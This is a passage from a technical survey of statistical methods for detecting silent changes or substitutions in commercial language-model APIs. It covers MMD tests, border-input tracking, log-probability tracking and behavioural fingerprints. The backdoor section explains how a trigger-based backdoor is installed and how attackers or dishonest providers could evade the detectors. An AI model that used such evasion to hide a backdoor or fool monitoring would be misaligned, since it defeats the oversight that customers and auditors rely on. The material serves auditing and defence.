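The exact-match kernel's theoretical guarantee is of little use in a small sample of long answers, because very few of the answers will be identical. Suppose a model had 1,000 equally likely continuations of each prompt. Ten samples per prompt form 45 pairs, so 25 prompts would produce on average about one identical pair in the whole baseline. Real models have far more than 1,000 plausible ways to continue a paragraph. The all-substrings kernel avoids this problem because different answers still share words and phrases, but it is so slow that Gao and colleagues ran fewer simulations with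 it than with the other kernels.

The Hamming kernel is quick to compute and gives partial credit to outputs that match at some positions. But the resulting MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position, not on which tokens appear together. Suppose an agent used to answer "approve now" or "reject later" and now answers "approve later" or "reject now", with each version splitting its answers evenly. The two versions never give the same answer, so the total variation distance is 1, the maximum. Yet each word appears at each position as often as before, so the Hamming MMD is 0. The kernel also exaggerates some trivial changes. If a model starts to open its answers with "Sure," every later token shifts, and otherwise identical answers may match at hardly any position.

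Despite these flaws, the Hamming kernel did much better in most of Gao and colleagues' experiments, which compared the two kernels on a Llama model with about 10 samples per prompt. Compression here means storing the model's weights with fewer bits, and a watermark is a slight bias in token choice that lets the provider recognize its own text.

| Prompts | Alteration | Power, Hamming | Power, exact match |
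|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages in five languages | Watermark | 100% | 4% |
| | 4-bit compression | 93% | 5% |
| | 8-bit compression | 79% | 4% |
| Programming tasks | Watermark | 99% | 46% |
| | 4-bit compression | 100% | 77% |
| | 8-bit compression | 32% | 16% |

The exact-match kernel did better on programming tasks than on Wikipedia, probably because code varies less and the model repeats itself more often. It works better still when there are only a few possible outputs. Wang and colleagues applied it to the name of the tool that an agent called, using 20 tasks and 50 samples of each. Their test distinguished all 630 pairs of models and gave no false positives when comparing a model with itself.

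Computing time is rarely a problem at these sample sizes, although the number of comparisons in an MMD grows with the square of the sample size. For very large samples, *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes counting the baseline outputs whose nearest neighbor in the pooled data is also a baseline output. The paper tests this on tasks such as telling human from machine text, but not on updated models.

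### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues built Model Equality Testing on the Hamming kernel. They evaluated it on five models, which continued Wikipedia passages with up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. They altered each model by compressing it or adding a watermark, then ran the test repeatedly on fresh samples to measure how often it detected the change. They used ten different sets of 25 passages so that the results would not depend on one lucky choice.

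The test's median power was 77.4%, but its power varied widely. It always detected 8-bit compression of Llama-3 70B but detected it in Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely more than the false-alarm rate. A method that works well on one model may work poorly on another, so a tester should measure its power on the model in question if the weights are available.

The test started with little power to detect fp16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32, and its power rose slowly with more samples. But some of the tests based on exact matches detected the difference every time once they had enough samples. Gao and colleagues conclude that the two formats differ in ways that the Hamming kernel barely detects. The best kernel for 10 samples per prompt may therefore be a poor choice for 100.

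Further training was easier to detect. Very light training on computer code, with about 1,000 examples, a very low learning rate and only 42 weight updates in the first pass, altered a Llama model's continuations of Wikipedia passages. Power rose sooner when the training data came from Wikipedia instead. Changing the temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 was even easier to detect, with a power of at least 97% in all three models.

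These results come from comparing tokens, but many providers return only finished text, so the tester has to compare characters instead. This lowers the test's power. For Llama-3 8B, the chance of detecting 8-bit compression fell from 79% to 30%, and the chance of detecting a watermark fell from 100% to 62%. Taking 50 samples per prompt instead of 10 raised these figures to 96% and 100%, and Gao and colleagues put the cost below $5 per audit. If only one side is expensive to sample, taking more samples from the other side helps slightly.

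### The Llama survey of 2024

Gao and colleagues surveyed 31 Llama services from nine companies in July and August 2024. They accepted both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights as correct, so a service failed only if its outputs differed from both. They set the false-alarm rate at 1%, repeated each comparison on ten samples, and failed a service if at least half of the comparisons raised an alarm. They also tested the smaller models on programming and chat prompts, which exposed more differences than the Wikipedia prompts did.

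The eleven that failed were all four services from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Perplexity's answers were also less varied. In the examples the paper prints, each completion looks normal by itself, but Perplexity's service completed a reference to a film book with the same publisher and year all three times, while Meta's weights gave varying details.

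The survey describes the services as they were more than two years ago, and providers may have changed their software and models since. Even then, the 20 services that passed could have had changes that the test missed. Under the survey's strict rules, the test always detected 4-bit compression but never detected 8-bit compression of Llama-3 8B, and it detected a watermark between 6% and 50% of the time, depending on the model. One of the authors, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

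A large distance also does not show whether a service has become worse. Meta's 32-bit weights for Llama-3.1 8B solved 67% of programming tasks. The services from Fireworks and Groq both differed significantly from these weights on the tasks, but Fireworks's solved 68% and Groq's only 26%. Across all pairs of implementations, the MMD correlated moderately with the size of the gap in accuracy (R² of 0.39), so Gao and colleagues suggest treating a large distance as a reason to check quality by hand.

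Wang and colleagues later found that failures can also come from a system prompt, a set of instructions that companies serving models often add and customers do not see. The researchers left the weights of five models unchanged and tested each model with three system prompts, the shortest of which was a single space. Model Equality Testing raised an alarm in 10 of the 15 cases, including three of the five with only the space, while the researchers' own test of tool choices raised an alarm in one of the 15.

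Wang and colleagues count these alarms as false because they want to know whether a provider has substituted another model. A business that wants to know whether its service behaves differently may consider the alarms correct, since a hidden instruction can change the output distribution as much as new weights can. Tool choices are a good basis for checking which model is running, but text is better for detecting any change the provider has made.

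### Comparing one feature at a time

An MMD alarm on raw text says little about what changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Dima and colleagues use, compares a single numerical feature, such as the word count, and so gives a result that is easier to interpret. For each value $x$, the tester finds the share of outputs in each sample that score $x$ or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

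$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{baseline}}(x) - F_{\text{later}}(x) \right|$$

If 60% of the baseline answers and 45% of the later ones have at most 100 words, $D$ is at least 0.15. Unlike a comparison of averages, the test can detect a change in which half the answers become shorter and half longer. For two large samples of equal size $n$, the 5% threshold for $D$ is about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$.

Dima and colleagues tested how small a change this could detect by mixing texts from two OpenAI models. With 11,000 texts per sample, comparing word counts almost always detected a 3% difference in the mixture but never a 2% difference. With 22,000 texts, it usually detected 2% but never 1%. These limits follow from the formula, since replacing 2% of the texts can move $D$ by at most 0.02, even if the replacements all have completely different lengths, and the threshold for 11,000 texts is 0.018. The samples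 also overlapped, which removed much of the usual random variation, so the cutoff would be less sharp with separate samples. A behavior that appears only under a rare trigger also changes only a small share of the texts, so it can be missed for the same reason.

Word count, which is easy to compute, was more sensitive than any of the psychological scores that Dima and colleagues calculated. Sentiment was the second most sensitive feature, and they used it to look for hidden instructions. They had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews with ordinary instructions, 3,000 with an added line calling it the saddest model ever, and 3,000 with a line calling it the happiest. Each added line also included an instruction to ignore that line. The reviews looked normal, but the test detected both additions with p-values below 10⁻²⁴.

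The average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.58 with ordinary instructions, 0.42 with the "saddest" line and 0.48 with the "happiest" line. So the happy instruction made the reviews less positive. The test correctly detected a change, but a tester who guessed the hidden instruction's content from the direction of the shift would have been wrong.

Fisher's method combines the p-values of several features by calculating $-2\sum \ln p_i$ and comparing it with a chi-squared distribution. Three features with a p-value of 10% each give a combined p-value of about 3%, although none would cause an alarm alone. The method assumes that the features are independent, which word count and vocabulary diversity may well not be. In that case the combined p-value will be too low, and dividing the false-alarm rate among the features is safer.

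The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works well when a tester has thousands of outputs and a continuous feature. For a yes-or-no score, such as whether the agent asked for confirmation, a comparison of two proportions is simpler. If nobody knows which feature might change, a test on the whole text needs fewer assumptions.

### Comparing meanings after a deliberate change

Sometimes the tester makes the change, for example by rewording a prompt or switching to a cheaper model, and wants to know whether the answers still mean the same thing. A test on words or characters is too sensitive for this, because "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" give the same advice in different words.

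Rauba and colleagues compare outputs using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They sample the same number of outputs before and after the change. They then calculate the similarity between every pair of original outputs, and between every original output and every later one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarities measures the size of the effect, and shuffling the outputs gives the p-value.

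In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues put a role such as "Act as a doctor" in front of a healthcare question. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles changed the answers significantly, but three of the four other roles did, including a comedian and a child. Smaller models showed no such pattern, which the researchers take as a sign that these models are less robust. However, the experiment made 72 comparisons at the 5% level without correcting for multiple comparisons, so three or four would be significant by chance even if no role had an effect.

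A second experiment changed details in descriptions of patients. Some changes, such as a new name, should not affect the medical advice, while others, such as a higher cholesterol level, should. This design is useful because it measures both false alarms and missed changes. Phi-3 did best when the permitted false-alarm rate was 1%, and Mistral-7B did best when it was 5%. A third experiment compared other models' answers with GPT-4's, and only two models differed significantly. The others may have given similar advice, or the samples may have been too small to show a difference.

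The results depend heavily on the embedding model. The instruction to act as a doctor had no significant effect on the answers with OpenAI's ada-002, but had a p-value below 0.1% with each of three other embedding models. Replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with some of the alternative distances also made the effect significant. A tester should therefore choose the embedding model and the distance before seeing the results, because trying several and reporting the one that gives a significant result would make the p-value meaningless. Longer prompts hid the effects of the roles, and none was significant with prompts of 800 tokens or more.

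This method suits planned changes in which only the meaning of the outputs matters. The Hamming kernel is usually better for monitoring a provider for unannounced changes, because a shift in wording is often the first sign that the model has changed. Using prompts whose outputs are very sensitive to small changes in the model can make this monitoring much cheaper.

### Any difference, or one large enough to matter

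All of these tests check whether two distributions are exactly equal, which is often the wrong thing to check. With four million runs per sample, a test would usually detect a rise in the invoice agent's skip rate from 1% to 1.02%, which no operator would care about. And as Liu and Gandy point out, a test may find no difference because it had too little data.

Testers can avoid the first problem by raising the alarm only if the difference exceeds a set tolerance. To avoid the second, they can start by assuming that the difference is at least as large as some margin, and conclude that the versions are equivalent only if the data contradict this. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) recommends this approach for companies that call a compressed model nearly lossless, and says they must declare the margin in advance. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a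 rise larger than the margin and one to rule out a fall larger than it.

Showing that two samples have equivalent rates takes more data than people often expect. Suppose the invoice agent skips confirmation in 1% of runs both before and after an update. To have an 80% chance of showing that the rate has changed by less than one percentage point, at a 5% error rate, the operator needs about 1,700 runs per sample. Showing that it has changed by less than half a point takes four times as many runs.

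Label shuffling does not work for either kind of test. In *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) explain that shuffling relies on the two distributions being identical when no alarm is due. If the tester tolerates a small difference, the labels can carry information even when no alarm is due. These tests need another way to estimate the effect of chance, such as a normal approximation or a bootstrap, which resamples the data. Liu and Gandy found that the normal approximation can produce too many errors when the margin or the sample is small, while their bootstrap controlled errors but had less power.

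It is also hard to choose a margin for an MMD. In the example with two answers, shifts from 90% to 70% and from 50% to 30% both give 0.08, but detecting the second with 80% power takes about 93 samples per side instead of 62, because answers near an even split vary more. Zhou and colleagues adjust the MMD for this variation and suggest taking the margin from a pair of distributions whose difference the tester already accepts. For a language model, the margin could be the distance between its 32-bit and 16-bit versions.

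The operator can choose the margin for a behavior score directly, since the consequences of, say, a one-percentage-point rise in skipped confirmations are known. A sensible approach is to use a general test for any difference in the text to decide when to look closer, and to set margins on the few scores where a change could justify withdrawing the system.

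## Choosing prompts that react to small changes

Small changes to a model's weights barely affect most of its answers. If further training lowers a token's probability from 99.9% to 99.8%, detecting the difference takes about 23,500 samples per side, by the formula used for the invoice agent. On another prompt, the same training may turn an even choice into a near certainty, which a dozen samples would reveal. In *RESF*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured how much the prompt matters by training a backdoor into a small Qwen model in three ways. Their test detected the change in 14% to 24% of trials with one ordinary prompt, depending on the type of training, and in 42% to 89% with one prompt optimized for sensitivity.

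Hu and colleagues optimize their prompts using the model's original weights, which most customers don't have. A customer can still find sensitive prompts by looking for ones where the model's top two next tokens are almost equally likely.

### Near-ties between tokens

A border input is a prompt on which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next token. Suppose a model gives "Yes" and "Sure" the same score, and a small change in the weights raises the score of "Yes" by 0.01. At temperature 1, the probability of "Yes" rises from 50% to only 50.25%. At temperature 0.01, the same change raises it from 50% to 73%, because dividing the scores by a small temperature magnifies the gap between them. If "Yes" had started 2 points ahead, a low temperature would hide the change, because the model would answer "Yes" practically every time before and after it.

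| Temperature | Samples per side, tokens tied | Samples per side, tokens 2 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 628,000 | 1.5 million |
| 0.1 | 6,300 | 800 billion |
| 0.01 | 70 | out of reach |

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, prove a general version of this result. They measure how detectable a small change is by a signal-to-noise ratio:

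$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\, h^\top J^\top \Sigma J h$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, $h$ is the direction in which the weights move, and $J$ contains the rate at which each token's score responds to each weight. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of a single random draw, calculated from the token probabilities. With only two possible tokens, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{d^2\, p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

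where $p$ is the probability of the first token and $d$ is the rate at which the gap between the two scores changes. If the tokens are tied, $p$ stays at one half as the temperature falls, so the ratio grows without limit. Without a tie, $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially, much faster than $1/T^2$ grows, and the ratio goes to zero.

This ratio sets a limit on every possible test. For a small change of size $\varepsilon$ and $n$ samples, the lowest achievable miss rate is approximately

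$$\beta \approx P\left(Z \le z_{1-\alpha} - \varepsilon\sqrt{n}\,\mathrm{SNR}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\alpha$ the false-alarm rate. The result concerns only the first token of an answer. It also requires the change to move the tied scores by different amounts, since a tie survives if both scores rise equally. A random change meets this condition with probability 1, but somebody who knew the border inputs could deliberately choose a change that leaves the ties intact.

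In theory, exact ties should almost never occur, because scores can take any value. But Chauvin and colleagues found many, which they attribute to rounding and to the server noise that makes answers vary at temperature 0. The software picks the highest-scoring token at that setting, so the noise probably lets a tester see both tied tokens. If so, a provider that made its service fully deterministic would hide most border inputs at temperature 0.

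### Finding and rechecking border inputs

Chauvin and colleagues turned this into a monitoring method called B3IT, for Black-Box Border Input Tracking:

1. Send many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature the service allows, and record the first token of every answer.
2. Keep the prompts that gave more than one first token.
3. Sample each of these prompts 50 times to form the baseline.
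4. For each later check, sample them three times each and compare the tokens with the baseline.

The first step uses three draws per candidate, based on a calculation of how many requests the search takes. An evenly tied prompt produces both tied outputs within two draws half the time, and within three draws 75% of the time. If 1% of the candidates are border inputs, finding one takes on average 400 requests with two draws per candidate, 399 with three and 456 with four. Four draws would be better only if more than three quarters of the candidates were border inputs.

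Chauvin and colleagues tried 1,000 single-token prompts on each of 131 commercial services and found at least one border input on 73% of them. With 2,000 prompts, the share rose to 76%. It reached 78% when they included models that must first write out some reasoning, which makes each request more expensive. The researchers chose cheap services, so the figures may not apply to the most expensive models. The search failed on two services that hide the model's reasoning, because the tester never sees the first token.

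B3IT also needs a low temperature, which Claude Sonnet 5 and at least one OpenAI model don't allow. A tester can still look for tied tokens on such models, but the table above shows how much sensitivity the test loses at temperature 1.

Border inputs are specific to a model. A prompt that is a border input on one provider's copy of a model has 2.4 times the odds of other prompts of being one on another provider's copy. Between different models, the ratio is only 1.07. So after a real change, the tester may have to search for new border inputs. Leshin and colleagues avoid this by using the same ordinary-language prompts for every service and keeping them after a change.

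### False alarms with three samples

In its simplest form, B3IT raises an alarm if a token appears in one sample and not in the other. Suppose a border input has two evenly tied tokens and the baseline contains both. Three new samples from an unchanged model will all give the same token with probability

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 25\%$$

If all three new samples return the same one of two tied tokens, the rule reports a change because the other token is missing. Checking five such prompts and reporting a change if any of them differs would give a false alarm in 76% of checks. False alarms are more common with three tied tokens, because three samples include all three tokens only 22% of the time. Taking eight new samples reduces the false-alarm rate for one prompt with two tied tokens to 0.8%, but costs more than twice as much.

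In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead calculate the total variation distance between the baseline and the new samples for each of five prompts and average the results. With an evenly split baseline, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5, and a split of two to one gives 0.17. If a change breaks all five ties, the average is at least 0.5. An unchanged model reaches 0.5 only if all five prompts give three identical answers, which has a probability of 0.25⁵, or about one in 1,000.

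Even that rate is too high for a service checked every hour, because it would produce about nine false alarms a year. Waiting to see whether the difference persists delays the alarm but greatly reduces false ones, because an unchanged model is very unlikely to give such a result several days in a row by chance. Waiting helps less against a lasting shift in server load, which could alter the balance between tied tokens for days.

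### Results on altered models

Chauvin and colleagues evaluated B3IT on TinyChange, a benchmark they had built for an earlier paper. It creates altered copies of a model, from barely changed to badly damaged, by training it further, setting some of its weights to zero, or adding random noise to the weights. The mildest further training was a single step on one conversation. They used nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights.

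The results are ROC AUC values. Each detection method gives every comparison a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold chosen by the tester. The ROC curve plots the share of changes caught against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen comparison with an altered model scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison of the original with itself, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

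B3IT reached an average AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.2 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature 0, reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 for models altered by a single training step.

A test with an AUC of 0.9 can still miss many changes. If the scores of altered and unaltered models followed normal curves of equal width, such a test would detect about 57% of altered models at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and about 30% at 1%. The 0.9 is also an average over changes of very different sizes. TinyChange includes neither compression nor new system prompts, so these results don't show how well B3IT detects either.

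Sampling five prompts 10 times each worked better than sampling one prompt 50 times. A given change may leave one prompt's tie intact, and more samples of that prompt won't reveal the change.

### Twenty-three days of live monitoring

In a live test, Chauvin and colleagues searched 93 services for border inputs and monitored the 53 where they found them. They took three samples per prompt every day for 23 days. They counted a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight services met this condition.

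Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight changes. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model. Two other changes affected a DeepSeek model at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. They may be related to a similar replacement that Together announced on January 23, but that announcement does not show what the other two companies did.

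The confirmed case was the replacement of a whole model, which is about the easiest change to detect, so it provides little evidence of how well B3IT detects small changes. The number of changes B3IT missed is also unknown. The rule probably favored large changes, because a prompt scores only about 0.5, right at the threshold, when its output settles on one of its two old tokens, but 1 when the output is an entirely new token.

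Faults that affect only some requests are also difficult to detect. The software faults in Anthropic's Claude models in 2025 went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. If such a fault made 16% of requests always return the same one of two tied tokens, that token's share would rise from 50% to 58%. Detecting that change reliably takes about 610 samples per side, far more than the three B3IT uses.

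The method is cheap enough to run more often. At the monitored services' average prices, hourly checks would cost $0.52 per service per year.

### Tracking log-probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer, usually as natural logarithms. A tester can read these probabilities directly instead of estimating them from many sampled answers. In the first example above, the log-probability of "Yes" would rise from −0.693 to −0.688 at temperature 1. Whether a tester could detect this change depends on the server noise.

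Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" repeatedly and request one token of output each time. They average each token's log-probability over the baseline requests and over the later ones, and calculate

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{\text{baseline}} - \bar a_i^{\text{later}}\right|$$

where $m$ is the number of different tokens returned and $\bar a_i$ is the average log-probability of token $i$. If a token is missing from one response, they give it the lowest log-probability in that response, since its true value cannot be higher. Shuffling the requests between the two groups then gives a p-value.

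This paper introduced TinyChange, in a version with five models and 290 altered copies. Log-probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.915 and costs $0.14 a year at one request per hour. At that rate, collecting a new sample takes about 10 hours, because each side of the comparison uses 10 requests. Comparing accuracy on 100 algebra questions reached an AUC of 0.878, but asking every question hourly would cost $332 a year. The one-letter prompt "x" worked almost as well as longer prompts, because training usually changes weights throughout the model.

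All the methods had trouble with LoRA, a popular technique that trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights. In one model, a single step of full training moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as a single LoRA step.

The researchers also queried 189 services from 10 providers every hour over more than four months. For each service, they compared 24 consecutive responses with the next 24, moving forward one hour at a time. They reported a change only if $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This gave 37 suspected changes on 29 services, or about 0.86 per service per year. All but three affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable.

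These changes are only suspected, because the researchers had no record of what the providers had done. They asked four providers about earlier alarms: Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The strict threshold makes false alarms from ordinary noise unlikely, but it also excludes subtle changes. An $S$ of 1 corresponds to token probabilities changing by a factor of about 2.7, so a single training step that the test could detect in the laboratory might never have triggered an alarm in the field.

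The main obstacle to tracking log-probabilities is that most services don't return them. Only 164 (23%) of the 710 services that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, did. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 output tokens per request to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which makes each request more expensive. When log-probabilities are available, tracking them is cheaper than B3IT and needs no search for special prompts. B3IT is useful for the many services that don't return them.

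### Detecting the installation of a backdoor

A backdoor can leave a model's ordinary performance intact. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to agree with any answer the user suggests if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". Without that phrase, the model answers about 88% of questions correctly, as it would without the backdoor. An accuracy test would therefore miss the backdoor unless somebody guessed the phrase. But installing the backdoor changed weights that the model also uses for other prompts, so a sufficiently sensitive prompt may reveal the change.

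In *ESF*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the original weights of five models to craft prompts whose first output token was especially sensitive to changes, and recorded the 50 most likely tokens for each prompt. They did not choose any prompt for its connection to the trigger they would later train into the models. They then trained the models on 5,000 examples, 500 of which contained the trigger and a specific wrong answer. The test raises an alarm if the suspect model gives a token outside those 50. As a control, the researchers also trained the models on 5,000 clean examples.

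| Training method | Detected with 1 prompt, clean data | Detected with 1 prompt, backdoor | Detected with 5 prompts, clean data | Detected with 5 prompts, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 72–100% | 76–100% | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | 56–80% | 63–87% | 99.8–100% | 99.8–100% |
| Last three layers only | 46–95% | 48–96% | 100% | 99.6–100% |

The ranges cover the five models. With five prompts, the test detected at least 99.6% of the backdoored models without the trigger. The test gave no false alarms on an unaltered model as long as the service sampled only from the model's 50 most likely tokens. When the service sampled from the top 100, the false-alarm rate with five prompts was 2.8%.

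The test raised the alarm almost as often for clean training as for malicious training, so it could detect that somebody had trained the model but not whether the training was malicious. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) finds the same problem in methods that compare a trained model with its original version. It recommends using a stricter control, a clean model trained on data that contains the trigger but doesn't pair it with harmful behavior. An alarm can justify an investigation, but a provider that updates its models every week will set off many alarms with harmless causes.

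Hu and colleagues got similar results by crafting prompts another way and sampling each up to 100 times. With five prompts, they detected 96% to 100% of backdoored models and reported false-alarm rates of at most 0.54%. In a small Qwen model, they detected 98.8% of cases after only 10 steps of training on the poisoned data. Crafting 100 prompts for a model with 7 billion parameters took about eight hours on two processors.

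Both studies relied on the original weights. Chauvin and colleagues did not test B3IT or log-probability tracking on backdoored models. However, both methods can often detect a single harmless training step, so they could plausibly also detect the installation of a backdoor through ordinary training. A short LoRA run would be harder to detect.

An attacker could also try to evade the test. When Bai and colleagues let an attacker train a model to keep its original outputs on leaked test prompts, detection with one leaked prompt fell to 0%, though prompts that had not leaked still worked well. An attacker who controls the service might not need leaked prompts, because the crafted prompts look like gibberish and are easy to recognize. Making the prompts look more natural lowered detection with five prompts to 93.4%. B3IT's single-token prompts and the repeated letter "x" look just as unusual,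 so a dishonest provider could send them to an unaltered copy of the model.

An attacker could also leave the model unchanged and have the provider's software send only requests containing the trigger to a second, malicious model. The answers to every other prompt would stay the same, so no choice of border inputs would reveal the attack. Because a baseline may already contain a backdoor, an operator who wants this protection needs to find the sensitive prompts and sample them while there is still good reason to trust the model.

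## Identifying which model is answering

A company that pays for a particular model may want to know whether the service is really running it. One way to check is to look for a behavioral fingerprint, a pattern in a model's outputs that distinguishes it from other models. A fingerprint should remain recognizable after minor updates, whereas a change detector should react to any update, however small. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, distinguish false matches, which accept an unrelated model, from false misses, which reject a legitimate or derived one. They expect a good fingerprint to withstand further training, compression and changed prompts. The border inputs used by B3IT would make a poor fingerprint because a single training step can alter them.

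In closed-set identification, the tester compares a service with a library of known models and picks the best match. This method always returns a name, so the name is wrong if the true model is missing from the library. Open-set identification also allows the answer "none of these", so the tester must set a limit on how distant the best match may be. In verification, the tester compares the service with a trusted source of the model it claims to run, such as the developer's own service, and accepts the claim if the two are close enough. The tester doesn't need to know which other model the provider might be using.

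### Fingerprints from one-word answers

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) builds fingerprints of language models from their answers to trivial requests such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Language models are bad at choosing at random, and the answers they overuse differ from model to model. In 30 attempts, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5's most common answer was 47 and Llama 3.3's was 53.

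The full set has ten tasks, including naming a color, an animal or a city and flipping a coin, each written in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Bruckner sent these 40 prompts to 165 models through OpenRouter, 30 times each at temperature 1 (15 times for expensive models) and three times at temperature 0. The 326,047 responses cost $34.44. Despite the paper's title, some answers take up to six tokens.

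For each prompt, the distance between two models is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answer distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = H\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy in bits, which is 0 for an answer that never varies and 1 for a fair coin. If one model answers heads 90% of the time and another 50%, the distance is 0.88 − (0.47 + 1)/2, or about 0.15. Bruckner averages the distances over all prompts. The median distance was 0.463 between different models and 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers, which differ by chance because the samples are small.

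To measure errors, Bruckner made 165 comparisons of a model with itself and 27,060 comparisons of different models. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false misses and false matches are equally common:

| Prompts used | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 7.3% |

With eight prompts, a check takes about 120 short answers. The 7.3% error rate is fairly imprecise because it reflects only about 12 of the 165 models failing to match themselves. It may also understate false matches, since most of the 27,060 pairs are unrelated models, while a provider cutting costs might well choose a smaller model from the same family. If only one service in 20 used the wrong model, most of the test's alarms would be false.

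Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use only five prompts but sample each more often. They collect 1,000 answers per prompt from a trusted service and 50 from the service under test, compare the counts with a chi-squared test, and combine the five p-values. They tested 16 current models. For the four claimed models whose costs they analyzed, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, at $0.003 to $0.048 per check. But that accuracy is averaged over 15 substitutes for every honest service, so it is consistent with wrongly flagging up to 8% of honest services.

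### Stability across providers, temperatures and time

OpenRouter sends requests for the same model to different companies, so Bruckner could compare 34 pairs of providers serving the same model. The median distance between providers was 0.227, which is larger than the distance within one service but about half the distance between different models. Using a reference from a different provider lowered the AUC from 0.971 to 0.880.

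Ten of the 34 pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. That cutoff is far below the typical distance between different models, so Bruckner overstates the result in describing these ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do. GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI, for example, were 0.392 apart, less than the median for different models. The description fits only extreme cases, such as a small Llama model at Cloudflare and Parasail, 0.716 apart. Models sold under different names can also be very close. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was only 0.141 from an open Qwen model, as close as two samples of one model usually are, though this doesn't prove that the weights are the same.

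There is less evidence on temperature. At one provider, 90.4% of prompts got the same answer on every attempt at temperature 0. This shows that answers are repeatable at that setting, but not that they would match a fingerprint taken at temperature 1. When Miao and colleagues lowered the temperature of GLM-5.3 from 1 to 0.2 or less, their test flagged the genuine model at least 94% of the time.

Bruckner's data can't show how a fingerprint drifts over months, because the two halves compared for each model consist of alternating responses from the same collection period. A tester should therefore collect a new reference whenever the developer announces an update, and preferably for every important check.

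### Crafted queries and a trained classifier

In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) instead use few queries and long answers. They chose eight queries to bring out differences between models, such as questions about a model's origin, requests it should refuse, and sentences that mix languages. A small neural network combines embeddings of the queries and answers. For closed-set identification, the network picks one of 42 models, the newest from 2024. For open-set identification, it produces a signature that the tester compares with a library of signatures.

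| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choosing among 42 models, 3 queries | 90% |
| Choosing among 42 models, 8 queries | 95.3% |
| Matching signatures, models used in training | 91% |
| Matching signatures, model added to the library later | 81% |
| Recognizing that a model is missing from the library | 82% |

These figures are not directly comparable with Bruckner's error rates, because choosing the best of 42 candidates is a different task from accepting or rejecting one claim. In practice, LLMmap needs a classifier trained on many examples, while a tester can calculate Bruckner's distance from answer counts alone.

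A model's answer to "Who created you?" can help identify it even when the answer is false. Phi-3-mini answers that it is GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answers that it is Phi, so the error helps distinguish the two. Such answers are unreliable if taken literally, since only one of the 42 models correctly gave its exact version.

Derived models are difficult for both kinds of fingerprint, because light further training can leave a model's fingerprint almost unchanged, while heavy training can erase its resemblance to the parent's. LLMmap identified Llama-3-70B-Instruct only about 85% of the time, mainly because it confused the model with close relatives such as Smaug, a version further trained by another company. But when *Beyond QA Matching* used LLMmap to trace 22 derived models to their parents, the right parent ranked first in only five cases. Bruckner's fingerprints matched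 59.5% of models to the right family, compared with 18.4% by chance, and placed an Nvidia model derived from Llama closer to Qwen than to any Llama model.

### Compression, system prompts and hidden reasoning

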